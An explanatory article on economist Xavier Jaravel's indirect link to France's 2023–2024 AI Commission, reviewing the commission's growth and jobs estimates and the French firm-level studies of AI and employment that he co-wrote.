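# Xavier Jaravel and France's 2023–2024 Commission de l'intelligence artificielle

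## The commission of September 2023 and Jaravel's place outside it

Xavier Jaravel, born in 1989, is a French economist and a professor at the London School of Economics. Since March 2025 he has also headed the Conseil d'analyse économique (CAE), a council of economists attached to the French prime minister. The Commission de l'intelligence artificielle (French Artificial Intelligence Commission) was a group of experts that the French government set up in September 2023 to advise it on artificial intelligence (AI). It handed its report, "IA : notre ambition pour la France", to the French president on 13 March 2024. The report's 25 recommendations would cost about €5 billion of public money a year for five years.

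Jaravel was neither a member of the commission nor one of its rapporteurs, who investigate and draft for a French official commission and are listed separately from its members. The chapter on jobs in the commission's report cites a 2023 study of industrial machinery in French firms that Jaravel wrote with Philippe Aghion, Céline Antonin and Simon Bunel. Aghion co-chaired the commission and Bunel was a rapporteur. Jaravel published a study of AI in French firms with both of them in 2025.

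### The mandate and the thirty names

Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, launched the group on 19 September 2023 under the name "generative artificial intelligence committee". Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images or code. Her office published the mandate and the members' names the same day, in Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l’intelligence* (2023). The members had six months to make concrete proposals for adapting France's national AI strategy, whose first phase dated from 2018. Borne's office wanted more people trained in AI, more investment in French innovation, and rules suited to each sector.

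The commission's work included economics from the start. In the same press release, Aghion promised an analysis of AI's effects on employment, growth and inequality, and of how France could close the gap with American and Chinese investment.

Aghion, who studies innovation and is a professor at the Collège de France, was the only one of the fifteen members whom the government introduced as an economist. His co-chair, Anne Bouverot, chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, one of the country's most selective colleges. Of the other thirteen, the government identified five by their company jobs in its press release: Joëlle Barral at Google, Yann Le Cun at Meta, Arthur Mensch at the French AI developer Mistral, Bernard Charlès at the software maker Dassault Systèmes and Nozha Boujemaa at the sports retailer Decathlon. Isabelle Ryl ran a Paris AI research institute, Gaël Varoquaux was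 a computer scientist, Alexandra Bensamoun was a law professor and Franca Salis-Madinier came from the CFDT trade union. The rest were Gilles Babinet, president of the national digital council; Luc Julia, whom the government described as an expert in generative AI; Martin Tisné, co-founder of the Open Government Partnership; and Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become a consultant.

The finished report, whose English version is the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), lists the same fifteen names at the front. It also lists two general rapporteurs, Arno Amabile and Cyprien Canivenc, and thirteen other rapporteurs, including Bunel. Jaravel is not among these thirty people. He is also missing from the official list drawn up at the start of the work, so it is hard to see how he could have held a formal post.

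Like Aghion, Bunel was both a member of the commission and a co-author of Jaravel's. EconPapers' *Details about Simon Bunel*, a catalogue entry from September 2022, lists him at the Banque de France, the Paris School of Economics, the innovation laboratory of the Collège de France and Insee, the national statistics office. He and Aghion had already written *The Power of Creative Destruction* (2020) with Antonin, which the AI & Society Institute's *Dr Simon Bunel* lists first in his record. According to INSEAD's *Simon Bunel*, he joined that business school in January 2026 and is working there with Aghion and Alexandra Roulet on how AI adoption affects productivity and employment. So when the commission cited a paper by Aghion, Antonin, Bunel and Jaravel, two of the four authors were members of the commission, and Jaravel's work could appear in the footnotes without his taking part in the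 drafting.

### How the commission worked

The members and rapporteurs met in 23 plenary sessions, roughly one a week. Bouverot gave members of Parliament more detail two weeks after the report came out, and the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024) is the full transcript of that session. The plenaries took place on Fridays at the Collège de France. The commission heard more than 600 people, and about 7,000 took part in a national consultation through the Agora app.

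The French Artificial Intelligence Commission counts 600 hearings in its table of key figures, but its introduction describes hearings with 600 experts and stakeholders, which is closer to what Bouverot told Parliament. Either way, that is about 26 for each plenary session. The full group can hardly have questioned everyone at length, so for most people, giving evidence was probably a fairly light form of involvement.

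The members gave their "general approval" to the final report, which represented "a majority consensus" rather than unanimity, so a member's name on the list does not show that they backed each of the 25 recommendations. The commission also stressed that everyone served in a personal capacity and that it reached its conclusions independently of government and Parliament. Its independence from industry is less clear, since Barral, Le Cun and Mensch all worked for companies that build and sell AI.

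Jaravel may well have been one of the 600 people the commission heard, but no document found so far shows it. The commission published no list of them, and only a few names have come out in passing. Bouverot told members of the Assemblée nationale that the commission had talked with Cédric Villani, who wrote the government's 2018 AI report, and had heard the data protection authority, the Cnil. Aghion confirmed that it had heard one company when a deputy asked about it. Jaravel would have been an obvious person to call because he had written on automation with Aghion, the co-chair. Even so, a hearing would only have put him in the same position as several hundred others.

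### Jaravel's career

According to the press release that the Conseil d'analyse économique (CAE, 2025) issued when he became its head, Jaravel earned his doctorate at Harvard and served as an *inspecteur des finances*, a member of the corps of senior civil servants who audit the French state. He studies innovation, inclusive growth, inflation, international trade and inequality. In 2021 he won the prize for the best young French economist, awarded by *Le Monde* and the Cercle des économistes. He was already a member of the CAE when the prime minister appointed him its *président délégué* for five years, by an order of 17 March 2025. He succeeded Camille Landais.

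Much of Jaravel's work is about who gets to innovate and who gains from innovation. With co-authors, he has studied how family background affects a child's chance of becoming an inventor. In his 2023 book *Marie Curie habite dans le Morbihan* ("Marie Curie lives in Morbihan", a department in Brittany), he argues that France could innovate more by opening scientific and technical careers to people now kept out by income, schooling or geography. In his work on inflation, he similarly measures how price rises affect rich and poor households differently. AI was not his main subject when the commission met, and the commission drew on him for automation, which was closer to his main work.

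Jaravel chaired an unrelated official commission, which evaluated France Relance, the government's recovery plan after the first shock of covid-19. The Conseil d'analyse économique's summary of his career mentioned that post but not the AI commission. This omission proves little by itself, but it is consistent with the two lists of names.

He is also absent from the membership page of a later body with a similar brief, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique. Clara Chappaz, then minister for AI, formed it in 2025 from the old national digital council. 3IA Côte d'Azur's *Serena Villata appointed member of the Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) dates one of the appointments to 23 July of that year. The membership page lists seventeen people, including the co-chairs, Bouverot and Guillaume Poupard, and Antonin Bergeaud, who wrote the study of French occupations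 that the commission used in its jobs chapter.

### How a machine can cost jobs and create them

The research that ties Jaravel to the report is about whether a firm that automates ends up employing more people or fewer. Economists split the answer into two opposing effects. The example below uses invented figures.

If a translation agency with 100 employees translates 1,000 documents a week, each document takes a tenth of one person's week. If the agency then bought software that did a fifth of the work on every document, each would take 0.08 of a person's week, and 80 people could handle the same 1,000 documents. The 20 jobs the agency would no longer need are the displacement effect. The commission calls it the "crowding-out effect" in the English version of its report, and Aghion and Bunel usually call it a substitution effect.

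But the agency's costs have also fallen. Suppose it lowers its prices and customers respond by ordering 30% more. It now has 1,300 documents a week and needs 104 people (1,300 × 0.08). Higher sales have added 24 jobs to the 80, a gain called the productivity effect, so the agency employs four more people than before. If customers had ordered only 10% more, it would need 88 people, twelve fewer than before.

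The effect on employment therefore depends on how strongly buyers react. If a machine takes over a share *s* of the labour in each unit of output, sales must grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep employment unchanged. If it takes over a fifth of the labour, sales must grow by 25%, and if it takes over half, they must double. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission adds the creation of new tasks to the productivity effect, which makes the required sales growth somewhat lower than the formula implies.

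At a parliamentary round table on AI and employment in April 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Effets structurels prévisibles de l’intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l’emploi* (2026), the French deputy Olivier Fayssat made the pessimistic case. He expected AI to reduce ten clerks in a notary's office to one, and pointed out that the office would not have ten times as many deeds to process as a result. In the formula, this means *s* is 90%. Bunel, who was on the panel, granted that gains in market share do not work the same way in every sector. Optimists and pessimists about AI and jobs often disagree mainly about how much of the work AI takes and how much more people would buy at a lower price. This is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between notaries and factories.

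The commission itself also points out that the agency's extra orders have to come from somewhere. If all 300 come from a rival of the same size that has not bought the software, the rival drops from 1,000 documents to 700 and from 100 employees to 70. The first agency has gained four jobs, but total employment at the two agencies has fallen from 200 to 174.

### Comparing firms that adopt with firms that do not

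To find out which effect is larger in practice, economists need to know what would have happened to a firm without the new technology, but nobody can observe that. They often estimate it using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that adopted something with the change over the same period in a group that did not.

Suppose that firms which took up AI had 200 employees on average in 2018 and 220 in 2021, a rise of 10%. Firms which did not take it up went from 100 to 106, a rise of 6%. Comparing the two groups in 2021 alone would be useless, because the adopters were twice as large to begin with. Looking at the adopters alone would credit AI with the whole 10%, although some of that growth was happening everywhere. The method subtracts one change from the other:

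(10%) − (6%) = 4 percentage points

Those four points are the estimated effect of AI. The estimate depends on the assumption that the adopters would also have grown by 6% without AI. Researchers cannot test this directly, so they look at the years before adoption. If the two groups grew at the same pace until 2018 and then diverged, the assumption looks reasonable. If the adopters had been growing four points faster all along, the estimate is not evidence that AI affected growth. In 2024, Jaravel published a paper with Kirill Borusyak and Jann Spiess on how to make such estimates more reliable.

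The commission made this kind of comparison between 321 French firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 and 897 that did not. Bunel told the Assemblée nationale round table that some difficulties remain even when the two groups followed the same trend beforehand. Retrospective studies are necessarily late, which is a problem when the technology changes this fast. They also have to separate the effects of AI from those of other events in the same years, which in this case include covid-19. If the pandemic hit the non-adopters harder, perhaps because more of them ran restaurants or hotels, it explains part of the gap between the two groups.

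The two translation agencies show a third difficulty, which may be the most serious for drawing conclusions about a whole country. The agency with the software grew by 4% and its rival shrank by 30%. Difference-in-differences would give an effect of plus 34 percentage points, even though the market lost 26 jobs. The method uses the rival to estimate what would have happened without the technology, but the rival shrank because of the technology.

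## The report's growth and jobs chapters and the study by Jaravel they cite

The commission ran into this difficulty in chapter 1.4 of its report, on jobs. In chapter 1.3, on growth, it measured how much productivity growth had risen during two earlier waves of technology and assumed that AI would raise France's by about as much, without comparing firms. The footnotes to the growth chapter do not include Jaravel's work. Aghion and Bunel published a fuller version of the estimate three months later, under their names alone.

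### Ten years of faster growth

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) gives the growth rates behind the two analogies. In Europe, annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points, from 1.8% in 1899–1913 to 3.1% in 1921–1932, when factories were reorganising around electricity. In the United States, it rose by 0.8 points, from 1.4% in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, the years of the computer and the early internet.

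The French Artificial Intelligence Commission added these figures to the 1.35% a year at which it expected the French economy to grow anyway, and concluded that GDP in 2034 would be €250–420 billion higher. It did not state the GDP it started from, but €2,700 billion, roughly the size of the French economy at the time, reproduces both ends of the range:

- without AI: 2,700 × 1.0135¹⁰ ≈ €3,087 billion
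- with the digital analogy: 2,700 × 1.0215¹⁰ ≈ €3,340 billion, or €253 billion more
- with the electricity analogy: 2,700 × 1.0265¹⁰ ≈ €3,507 billion, or €420 billion more

The commission's summary says that annual growth "could double". That fits only the electricity analogy, in which growth is 2.65% instead of 1.35%. With the digital analogy, the growth rate rises by about 60%. Aghion gave Parliament a figure in between, about one percentage point a year for ten years, according to the Assemblée nationale transcript of March 2024. The chapter also refers once to a gain of €500 billion "presented above", which matches neither end of the range and may be left over from an earlier draft.

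The arithmetic is fine, but the estimates depend heavily on just two analogies, each of which credits a whole acceleration in growth to one technology. Europe in the 1920s was also recovering from a war, although Aghion and Bunel left out 1914–1920 to limit that problem. The digital analogy has a more serious problem, because France had the same computers as the United States and gained much less from them. The commission itself noted that wealth per head grew by 29% in the United States between 2001 and 2022 and by 14% in France. Even the lower estimate therefore depends on France making better use of AI than it did of computers.

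The estimate also assumes that employment stays the same. Extra output per worker adds to GDP one for one only if the number of workers does not fall, and the commission left that question to its jobs chapter.

### Why the gain would be temporary

Productivity growth fell after both earlier waves, to 1.4% a year in Europe in 1933–1938 and 1% in the United States in 2008–2017, in each case below the rate before the wave. The commission expected the boost from AI to end too. Productivity would rise faster than usual while firms were adopting AI, and growth would return to 1.35% once they had all adopted it and reorganised their work. France's GDP would stay 8% to 14% above the level it would otherwise have reached, but the gap would stop widening.

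A gain from faster innovation would keep growing for as long as AI helped researchers find more ideas every year. Suppose, as an invented example, that this added 0.3 points a year to productivity growth. After ten years GDP would be only 3% higher, much less than in the adoption scenario. The gain would pass the 8% mark after about 27 years and reach 16% after fifty, when it would still be growing.

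The commission's examples were AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, and GNoME, which proposed 2.2 million new materials. It declined to quantify this effect, partly because the materials still need laboratory testing. It also saw a risk in the dominance of the American technology giants. In its view, these companies first raised productivity and then, after about 2005, held it back by keeping new competitors out. In AI, they are dominant from the start, especially in data and computing power.

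### Acemoglu's much smaller number

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, arrived at a far lower estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He built it up from tasks instead of taking it from history, by multiplying four numbers:

share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI × share of those where using AI pays × saving in labour costs × share of labour in the cost of those tasks

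With Acemoglu's values, this gives 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7% over ten years. That is 0.07 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the commission's lower figure. Only a small part of the gap comes from the difference in what the two figures measure. Acemoglu estimated total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, while the historical analogies use output per unit of labour, which also rises when firms give workers more equipment.

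Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula and replaced three of the four numbers:

- They raised the exposed share from about 20% to 60%, a figure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).
- They raised the share of exposed tasks where AI pays from 23% to 50%. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at current prices. Computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, and at that pace the share would reach roughly half within ten years.
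- They raised the labour saving from 27% to 40% by including an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster with AI. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was too narrow.

The result is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 6.8% over ten years and 0.68 percentage points a year. With the lowest value in the literature for every term, they got 0.07 points a year, and with the highest, 1.24. They called 0.68 their median estimate, but it comes from one scenario they thought reasonable, not the middle of a distribution.

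On the commission's own arithmetic, 0.68 points would add about €214 billion to French GDP in 2034, and Acemoglu's 0.07 about €21 billion.

Most of the disagreement comes from exposure, which accounts for a factor of three. The 60% is also the weakest of the new numbers. The IMF researchers looked at the abilities that jobs require, not at tasks, and they did not measure shares of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the exposed share of GDP would be similar. A task-based study by the International Labour Organization (ILO) gives 18.5% for rich countries. Substituting only that figure lowers the result from 0.68 to 0.21. Acemoglu's 23% is also hard to defend, since it implies that AI gets no cheaper in ten years. Changing only that number to 50% roughly doubles his estimate of 0.07. Accepting both corrections gives an estimate well below the commission's and well above Acemoglu's.

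### What the machinery study found

In the jobs chapter, the commission asked whether the displacement effect or the productivity effect is larger. Its first piece of evidence, cited in footnote 26, is *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (2023), which Jaravel co-wrote with Aghion, Antonin and others.

The four economists used administrative records on French manufacturing from 1995 to 2017, covering sales, balance sheets, hours, pay and occupations. Their main measure was the value of a firm's industrial equipment, such as machine tools, conveyors and robots. It excludes computers and office equipment, so the study applies to AI only by analogy.

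They looked for jumps in a firm's stock of machines, defined as the largest tenth of all yearly changes. In these jumps, the value of the machines rose about 2.7-fold on average. They then compared employment in these firms with employment in others in the same narrow industry, which had been on a similar path beforehand. Afterwards, employment in the investing firms was about 0.2 log points higher (roughly 22%), and after ten years it was 0.4 log points higher (roughly 49%). Employment of unskilled industrial workers rose about as much as everyone else's. Sales and exports rose and export prices fell, while wages hardly changed.

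This does not establish cause, because a firm that wins a big order may buy machines and hire people at the same time. So the authors looked for firms whose machines had become cheaper or better for reasons unrelated to their own orders. Many French firms import machines from suppliers they have used for years. If one of those suppliers starts winning customers elsewhere in Europe, its machines have probably improved, and its existing French customers benefit by chance. Economists call this method a shift-share design. Firms whose suppliers gained customers elsewhere in Europe automated more and then employed more people. A 10% increase in automation went with about 3.7% more employment. The margin of error is wide, from a little over 1% to about 6%.

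The same method showed that employment fell at competing firms. As in the example of the two translation agencies, firms that automated may have grown at their rivals' expense. Jaravel and his co-authors therefore repeated the analysis for whole industries, where one French firm's gain at another's expense cancels out. Employment still rose, by about 9% for 10% more automation, but only in industries facing a lot of competition from imports. They found no significant effect in sheltered industries. The likely explanation is that many of the rivals losing business in the more open industries were abroad.

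For low-skilled jobs, "more" means a smaller percentage decline than at other firms. Firms that invested heavily in the late 1990s cut their low-skilled workforce by about 33% by 2017, while those that invested less cut theirs by 45%.

The commission's one-sentence summary accurately reported that firms that adopt more industrial machinery lower their prices, sell more and employ more people than competitors that do not. But it left out the falling employment at rivals and the condition about imports, the two findings that matter most for a national forecast. These would have been useful a page later, where the commission warned that AI adopters would probably take business from other firms but offered no French evidence on how much.

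### The 321 firms that adopted AI

For AI itself, the commission did its own comparison of 321 firms that adopted it and 897 that did not, using Insee's yearly survey of the technologies firms use. It left out firms that already had AI in 2018. Aghion presented the comparison to Parliament as new research.

Employment grew more in the adopting firms than in the others, after following a similar trend in both groups for the previous three years. The difference came mainly from new jobs rather than from firms keeping existing ones, and it was similar for men and women. The commission charted the effect up to 2021 but did not state its size in the text.

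Employment in one group, "intermediate administrative and commercial professions", fell in firms that used AI for administrative management or marketing, relative to firms that did not use AI in this way. These jobs rank between clerical staff and managers, and involve work similar to what the AI was used for. Aghion told Parliament that automation would threaten some of these jobs and that France would need to adapt its training and labour market.

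This is decent early evidence about a small number of firms over a short period. The firms all adopted AI before ChatGPT, so the evidence concerns older systems, such as those that classify data or make predictions. Aghion summarized the findings for Parliament by saying that adopting firms were net creators of jobs. A comparison between adopters and other firms cannot support that claim by itself, because part of the gap may be jobs lost at rivals.

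### From firms to the whole economy

The commission admitted that its comparison could not measure the effect on total employment. It cited an American study in which AI adoption was associated with higher employment across whole sectors, not only in the adopting firms. It also cited a study of customer service agents at one company, who became less likely to quit after getting an AI assistant. The commission took this as a sign that generative AI is good for employment, but lower turnover is weak evidence of how many jobs there will be.

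The machinery research probably offers the better guide. A companion paper, *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023), found that French commuting areas with more investment in machinery gained both jobs and wages. Comparing areas includes losses at nearby rivals but not at rivals elsewhere in the country, so the import condition from the main study still matters.

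If that condition carries over to AI, the optimistic result should hold for French firms that compete with foreigners but may fail for those that serve a local market. Bunel made a similar distinction in his answer about the notaries at the Assemblée nationale round table. He thought that gains in market share were real in manufacturing but not necessarily in purely domestic markets. Much of the office work that AI can do is in such domestic services. But Bunel also argued that if foreign firms adopt AI and French ones do not, the French firms lose business anyway, which could make slow adoption the worst case for jobs.

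Lower prices can also help firms outside the industry, because customers have money left to spend elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, by four economists at the French Treasury (Chopard, Cotet and colleagues, 2026), lists this among the forces that could offset the losses. They concluded that existing studies could not yet determine the total effect.

### Where the 5% comes from

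The commission's best-known claim about jobs is that AI could directly replace only 5% of them in a country like France. The figure appears to come from the ILO study, in which researchers scored the tasks in each occupation by how easily AI could do them. They counted an occupation as having high automation potential if AI could do a large part of its tasks. They counted it as having high potential for "augmentation", meaning that AI would help the worker, if AI could do a few tasks but most were hard to automate. The commission reported that 5.1% of jobs were in the first category and 13.4% in the second.

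The commission concluded from this that the task-based approach, too, predicts a positive effect on employment. That does not follow from the ILO figures, which show that AI could assist more jobs than it could replace, because assistance can also cost jobs if sales do not grow enough.

The commission also criticised a 2013 study in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. It said the study relied on subjective judgements and confused exposure with replacement. The second criticism is fair, but the first also applies to the 5% estimate, which depends on judgements about what AI can do and on where researchers draw the line between replacing and helping. The commission called such estimates an upper bound because they assume that firms will automate everything they can, whether or not it is profitable. They are an upper bound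 only for AI as it was in 2023, and the bound rises as the systems improve.

In June 2026, Chopard and colleagues compared the 5% with later estimates. Besides the IMF and the ILO, their sources included OpenAI, the bank Goldman Sachs, the consultancy Roland Berger, and the French economist Axelle Arquié, who modelled "agentic" AI (systems that carry out a series of tasks on their own). The table gives a selection of the estimates, in percent. A dash means the chart does not separate jobs at risk from the rest.

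| Estimate | Exposed to AI | Of which at risk |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, rich countries (2024) | 60 | 33 |
| Arquié, rich countries, agentic AI (2026) | 41 | – |
| OpenAI, United States (2026) | 30 | 18 |
| Goldman Sachs, United States (2023) | 25 | – |
| Roland Berger, France (2023) | 24 | 9 |
| ILO, rich countries (2023) | 18 | 5 |
| Arquié, France (2026) | 16 | – |
| The commission, France (2024) | 5 | – |
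| Acemoglu, United States (2024) | 5 | – |

The first column mixes different measures, which makes the commission's estimate look like the lowest. Arquié's 16% is the share of people's work, not of jobs, that AI could automate within two to five years; the share for current AI was 3.8%. Acemoglu's 5% is the share of tasks that AI would affect within ten years. The commission's 5% was the share of jobs that were replaceable, so it belongs in the second column, alongside 9% from Roland Berger, 18% from OpenAI and 33% from the IMF. It is almost certainly the ILO's figure, which is also in that column. The commission knew the IMF study and described it in the same chapter, including the finding that about half of the highly exposed jobs had high automation potential, but it put the ILO's lower number in the chapter's opening summary.

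## Jaravel's 2025 study of AI in French firms and his public statements

Those percentages are forecasts, and they depend on what researchers think AI can do. In May 2025, Jaravel published *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, a study of what had happened to jobs in French firms that adopted AI, with Aghion, Bunel, Thomas Mikaelsen, Alexandra Roulet and Jakob Egholt Søgaard. They found that employment and sales grew more in firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 than in firms that did not. Even occupations that economists had expected AI to replace grew. The paper is six pages long, and much of the detail is in its online appendix and in the slides the team presented at a conference in San Francisco in January 2025.

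### Who adopted AI

The six economists combined three sets of French records. A survey of technology use showed which firms used AI and for which of seven purposes, such as marketing, logistics or computer security. Payroll records gave hours and occupations up to 2022, and company accounts gave sales and capital up to 2023. The team kept only firms that did not use AI in 2017 and appeared in the data every year from 2014 to 2022. Of these 868 firms, 232 had adopted AI by 2020.

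The two groups were very different, as the averages in the slides of Aghion and colleagues show:

| | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 108 | 35 |
| Sales (€ million) | 40.7 | 9.8 |
| Labour productivity (€ thousand per worker) | 83 | 69 |
| Capital (€ thousand per worker) | 76 | 88 |
| Highly skilled workers | 33% | 16% |
| Engineers | 18% | 6% |
| Share of exports | 13% | 5% |
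| Age of firm (years) | 21 | 22 |

Adopters had less capital per worker, perhaps because many were in IT and scientific services, where firms need few machines. Most had bought ready-to-use software, and few firms outside the IT sector developed their own, so "adopting AI" in this study often just means buying software.

### About 5% more jobs and 5% more sales

The team used difference-in-differences and estimated the gap between the two groups separately for each year:

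log *Y*ᵢₜ = *α* + *δ*ₜ × *Adopt*ᵢ + *μ*ᵢ + *λ*ₛₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

*Y* is the employment or sales of firm *i* in year *t*, and *Adopt* is 1 for firms that took up AI and 0 for the others. *μ* controls for everything permanent about a firm, including the adopters' initial size, which was three times that of other firms. *λ* controls for whatever happened to the firm's whole industry *s* in that year. This deals with part of the covid problem, because the economists compared hotels with other hotels and not with software companies. *α* is a constant, *δ* is the extra growth of the adopters, and *ε* is everything the equation leaves unexplained.

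The estimate of *δ* was about 0.05, or roughly 5%, for both employment and sales. For an adopter of average size, the employment estimate equals about five jobs.

The slides show the margin of error only as bars on graphs, but a rough calculation suggests that it is wide. If the growth of individual firms over these years typically differs from the average by 30 percentage points (an assumed figure), the standard error is 0.3 × √(1/232 + 1/636), or about 2.3 percentage points. An estimated effect of 5% would then be barely distinguishable from zero, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5% and 9.5%.

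Employment and sales rose by the same amount, so sales per worker hardly changed. The economists interpreted the growth as a sign that AI had made the firms more productive. This is possible if the firms also cut their prices. In the example of the translation agency, each employee translated 25% more documents after the agency bought the software. If the agency had also cut its prices by a fifth, its 30% increase in orders would have raised its revenue by only 4%, the same as its employment. But the figures would look the same if a firm won more customers and hired in proportion, with no gain in productivity. Distinguishing the two explanations would require data on prices, which Jaravel and his co-authors had for exports in the machinery study.

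### Growth in jobs that AI was supposed to replace

The economists next split employment into three groups of occupations using Bergeaud's classification, which the commission had also relied on. Bergeaud scored each occupation on how many of its tasks AI could do and how likely AI was to replace the worker instead of helping. The table draws on the slides and the online appendix by Aghion and colleagues.

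| Occupations | Examples | Employment after adoption | Differences by use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed and replaceable | secretaries, accountants, telemarketers | rose | rose with AI for production or computer security; fell slightly with AI for administration |
| Exposed, but AI mostly helps | architects, graphic designers | rose slightly | rose with AI for production or personnel management; no change with AI for logistics |
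| Little exposed | cooks, roofers, housekeepers | no change | rose with AI for production; fell with AI for marketing and sales |

The first row was a surprise, and the economists summed up the graph on that slide as "Positive effect (!)". If AI were mainly replacing secretaries and accountants, firms with AI should employ fewer of them than similar firms without it. The economists explained that the purpose of the AI matters more than the occupation. A manufacturer that uses AI on its production line is not automating its secretaries' work, and it may need more secretaries if it sells more as a result. Office jobs shrink in firms that use AI for the paperwork itself.

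This explanation is sensible, and it fits well with the increase in all three groups when firms use AI for production. It fits less well with the result for computer security. Protecting a network with AI is unlikely to make a firm's products much cheaper, so it is hard to see why it would lead the firm to hire accountants. It seems more likely that firms that were already growing, and had more to protect, bought better security.

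The results by use are also the least certain part of the study. Seven uses and three groups of occupations give 21 comparisons, and about one in twenty would look statistically significant by chance alone. According to the slides, few firms used AI for administration. Assuming a fifth of the adopters did, the comparison would rest on about 46 firms. The margin of error, calculated as before, would be about nine percentage points either way, far too wide to establish a "slightly negative" effect.

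The team's interpretation of the occupational results changed between the January slides and the published version. In the slides, the economists concluded that the results "partially validate" classifications like Bergeaud's. In the published appendix, they reported that each group's share of a firm's workforce did not change after adoption, and described this as inconsistent with the classification. The two findings are hard to reconcile fully, since a group that does not grow should become a smaller share of a growing firm. The most likely explanation is that the differences between the groups are too small to measure in a sample of this size.

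### Is it the commission's comparison again?

In most respects, the study looks like a longer and more detailed version of the commission's comparison of 321 adopters and 897 other firms. Both use the same kind of survey and leave out firms that already had AI at the start. Adopters make up 26% of the commission's sample and 27% of the later one. The commission dated adoption to 2018–2020 and the published paper to 2017–2020, but the slides use both date ranges, so these are probably the same two rounds of the survey. The later sample may be smaller because firms had to appear in the data for nine years in a row.

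The economists do not mention the commission in the slides or the appendix, so neither document confirms that one project grew out of the other. But Aghion and Bunel were involved in both projects, so it would be surprising if the two were unrelated.

The 2025 study extended the employment results by a year, to 2022, and added sales figures. It also partly repeated the commission's one negative finding, a decline in some office jobs at firms that used AI for administration or marketing. But if many of the same firms appear in both comparisons, the second does not independently confirm the first.

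### What else could explain the gap

Aghion and colleagues listed two limitations. Another factor, such as a surge in demand, might have led firms both to adopt AI and to hire. The study also looked at what they called "first-generation" AI, which predates generative AI.

They answered the first by pointing out that in the machinery research, a simple comparison of firms gave much the same result as the more careful method based on foreign suppliers. That is reassuring about machines, but the same may not be true of software. A firm buys a conveyor belt when it needs to produce more, while it may buy AI because it has ambitious managers or many engineers, and such firms might have grown faster anyway. A related difficulty is that some firms adopted AI along with cloud computing, and the additional slides include separate graphs for them. If a firm modernises all its computer systems at once,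 it is hard to tell with this method how much of its growth is due to AI.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a study published by the Bank for International Settlements, addresses this problem differently, matching European firms with comparable American ones to isolate the effect of exposure to AI. It found that AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4% in the short run, mainly because firms invested more per worker, not because they cut jobs. This supports the French finding that adopters did not shed workers, though it provides less evidence on whether AI led them to hire.

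A bigger gap in the French evidence is the effect of adoption on rival firms. Suppose, for illustration, that the firms in the sample competed only with each other, and that the 232 adopters took all their extra business from the 636 others. With the average sizes above, the adopters could gain about 590 jobs (2.4%) while the others lost about 590 (2.6%). The study would report an effect of 5% even though total employment had not changed.

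The 5% figure is therefore decent evidence against the simplest pessimistic view, that firms buy AI to do the same work with fewer people. It does not establish whether AI adds jobs in France as a whole.

### French hiring since ChatGPT

Early evidence on generative AI is less encouraging, especially for young people. Insee (2026) reported in March that employment had been falling for two years in the activities most exposed to AI, notably computer programming, while value added in them rose. The pattern was the same in the United States and France, and in both countries the fall in employment appeared to affect mainly young people entering the profession. These figures cover whole sectors, so they include job losses at rival firms, which a comparison of firms leaves out. Rising output with fewer workers is what one would expect if the displacement effect were the larger one. But AI may not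 be the only cause, since software companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic.

*Generative AI*, a Banque de France study of 8 October 2026 by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since the end of 2022, hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more in the occupations that generative AI can most easily perform or assist. Bunel was again a co-author. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations and a link between how easily people can do a job from home and how easily AI can automate it.

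Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that total employment at firms reporting intensive use of AI was not clearly different from employment elsewhere, so these figures do not mean that 75,000 jobs disappear every year. For example, a firm with 100 employees that used to hire 20 people a year and lose 20 might now hire 14 and lose 14. A study of its total workforce would find no effect, because it would still have 100 employees, but there would be six fewer openings a year for people leaving university.

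Jaravel's study could not have detected this kind of change, because it measured how many people a firm employed, not how many it hired. The results on total employment also differ. Jaravel found that employment grew about 5% more at firms that adopted the older kind of AI than at other firms, while the Banque de France found no clear advantage among heavy users of AI after ChatGPT. However, the first result is about starting to use AI and the second is about using it a lot. It may also be too soon to tell whether generative AI will repeat the earlier result.

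In their June 2026 note for the French Treasury (DG Trésor), Chopard and colleagues attributed the uncertainty about total employment to the short time that had passed and firms' still limited use of AI. They too saw signs of a slowdown in the employment of young workers.

### The joint commentary of October 2025

Jaravel's most direct public statement on AI and jobs is an opinion piece he wrote with Aghion and Bunel for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers worldwide. It came out in October 2025, after Aghion had won that year's Nobel prize in economics, and Arab News ran it under the headline "Ignore the doomsayers". Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel (2025) wrote that they "disagree on both counts" with economists who expect AI to do little for productivity and to destroy jobs.

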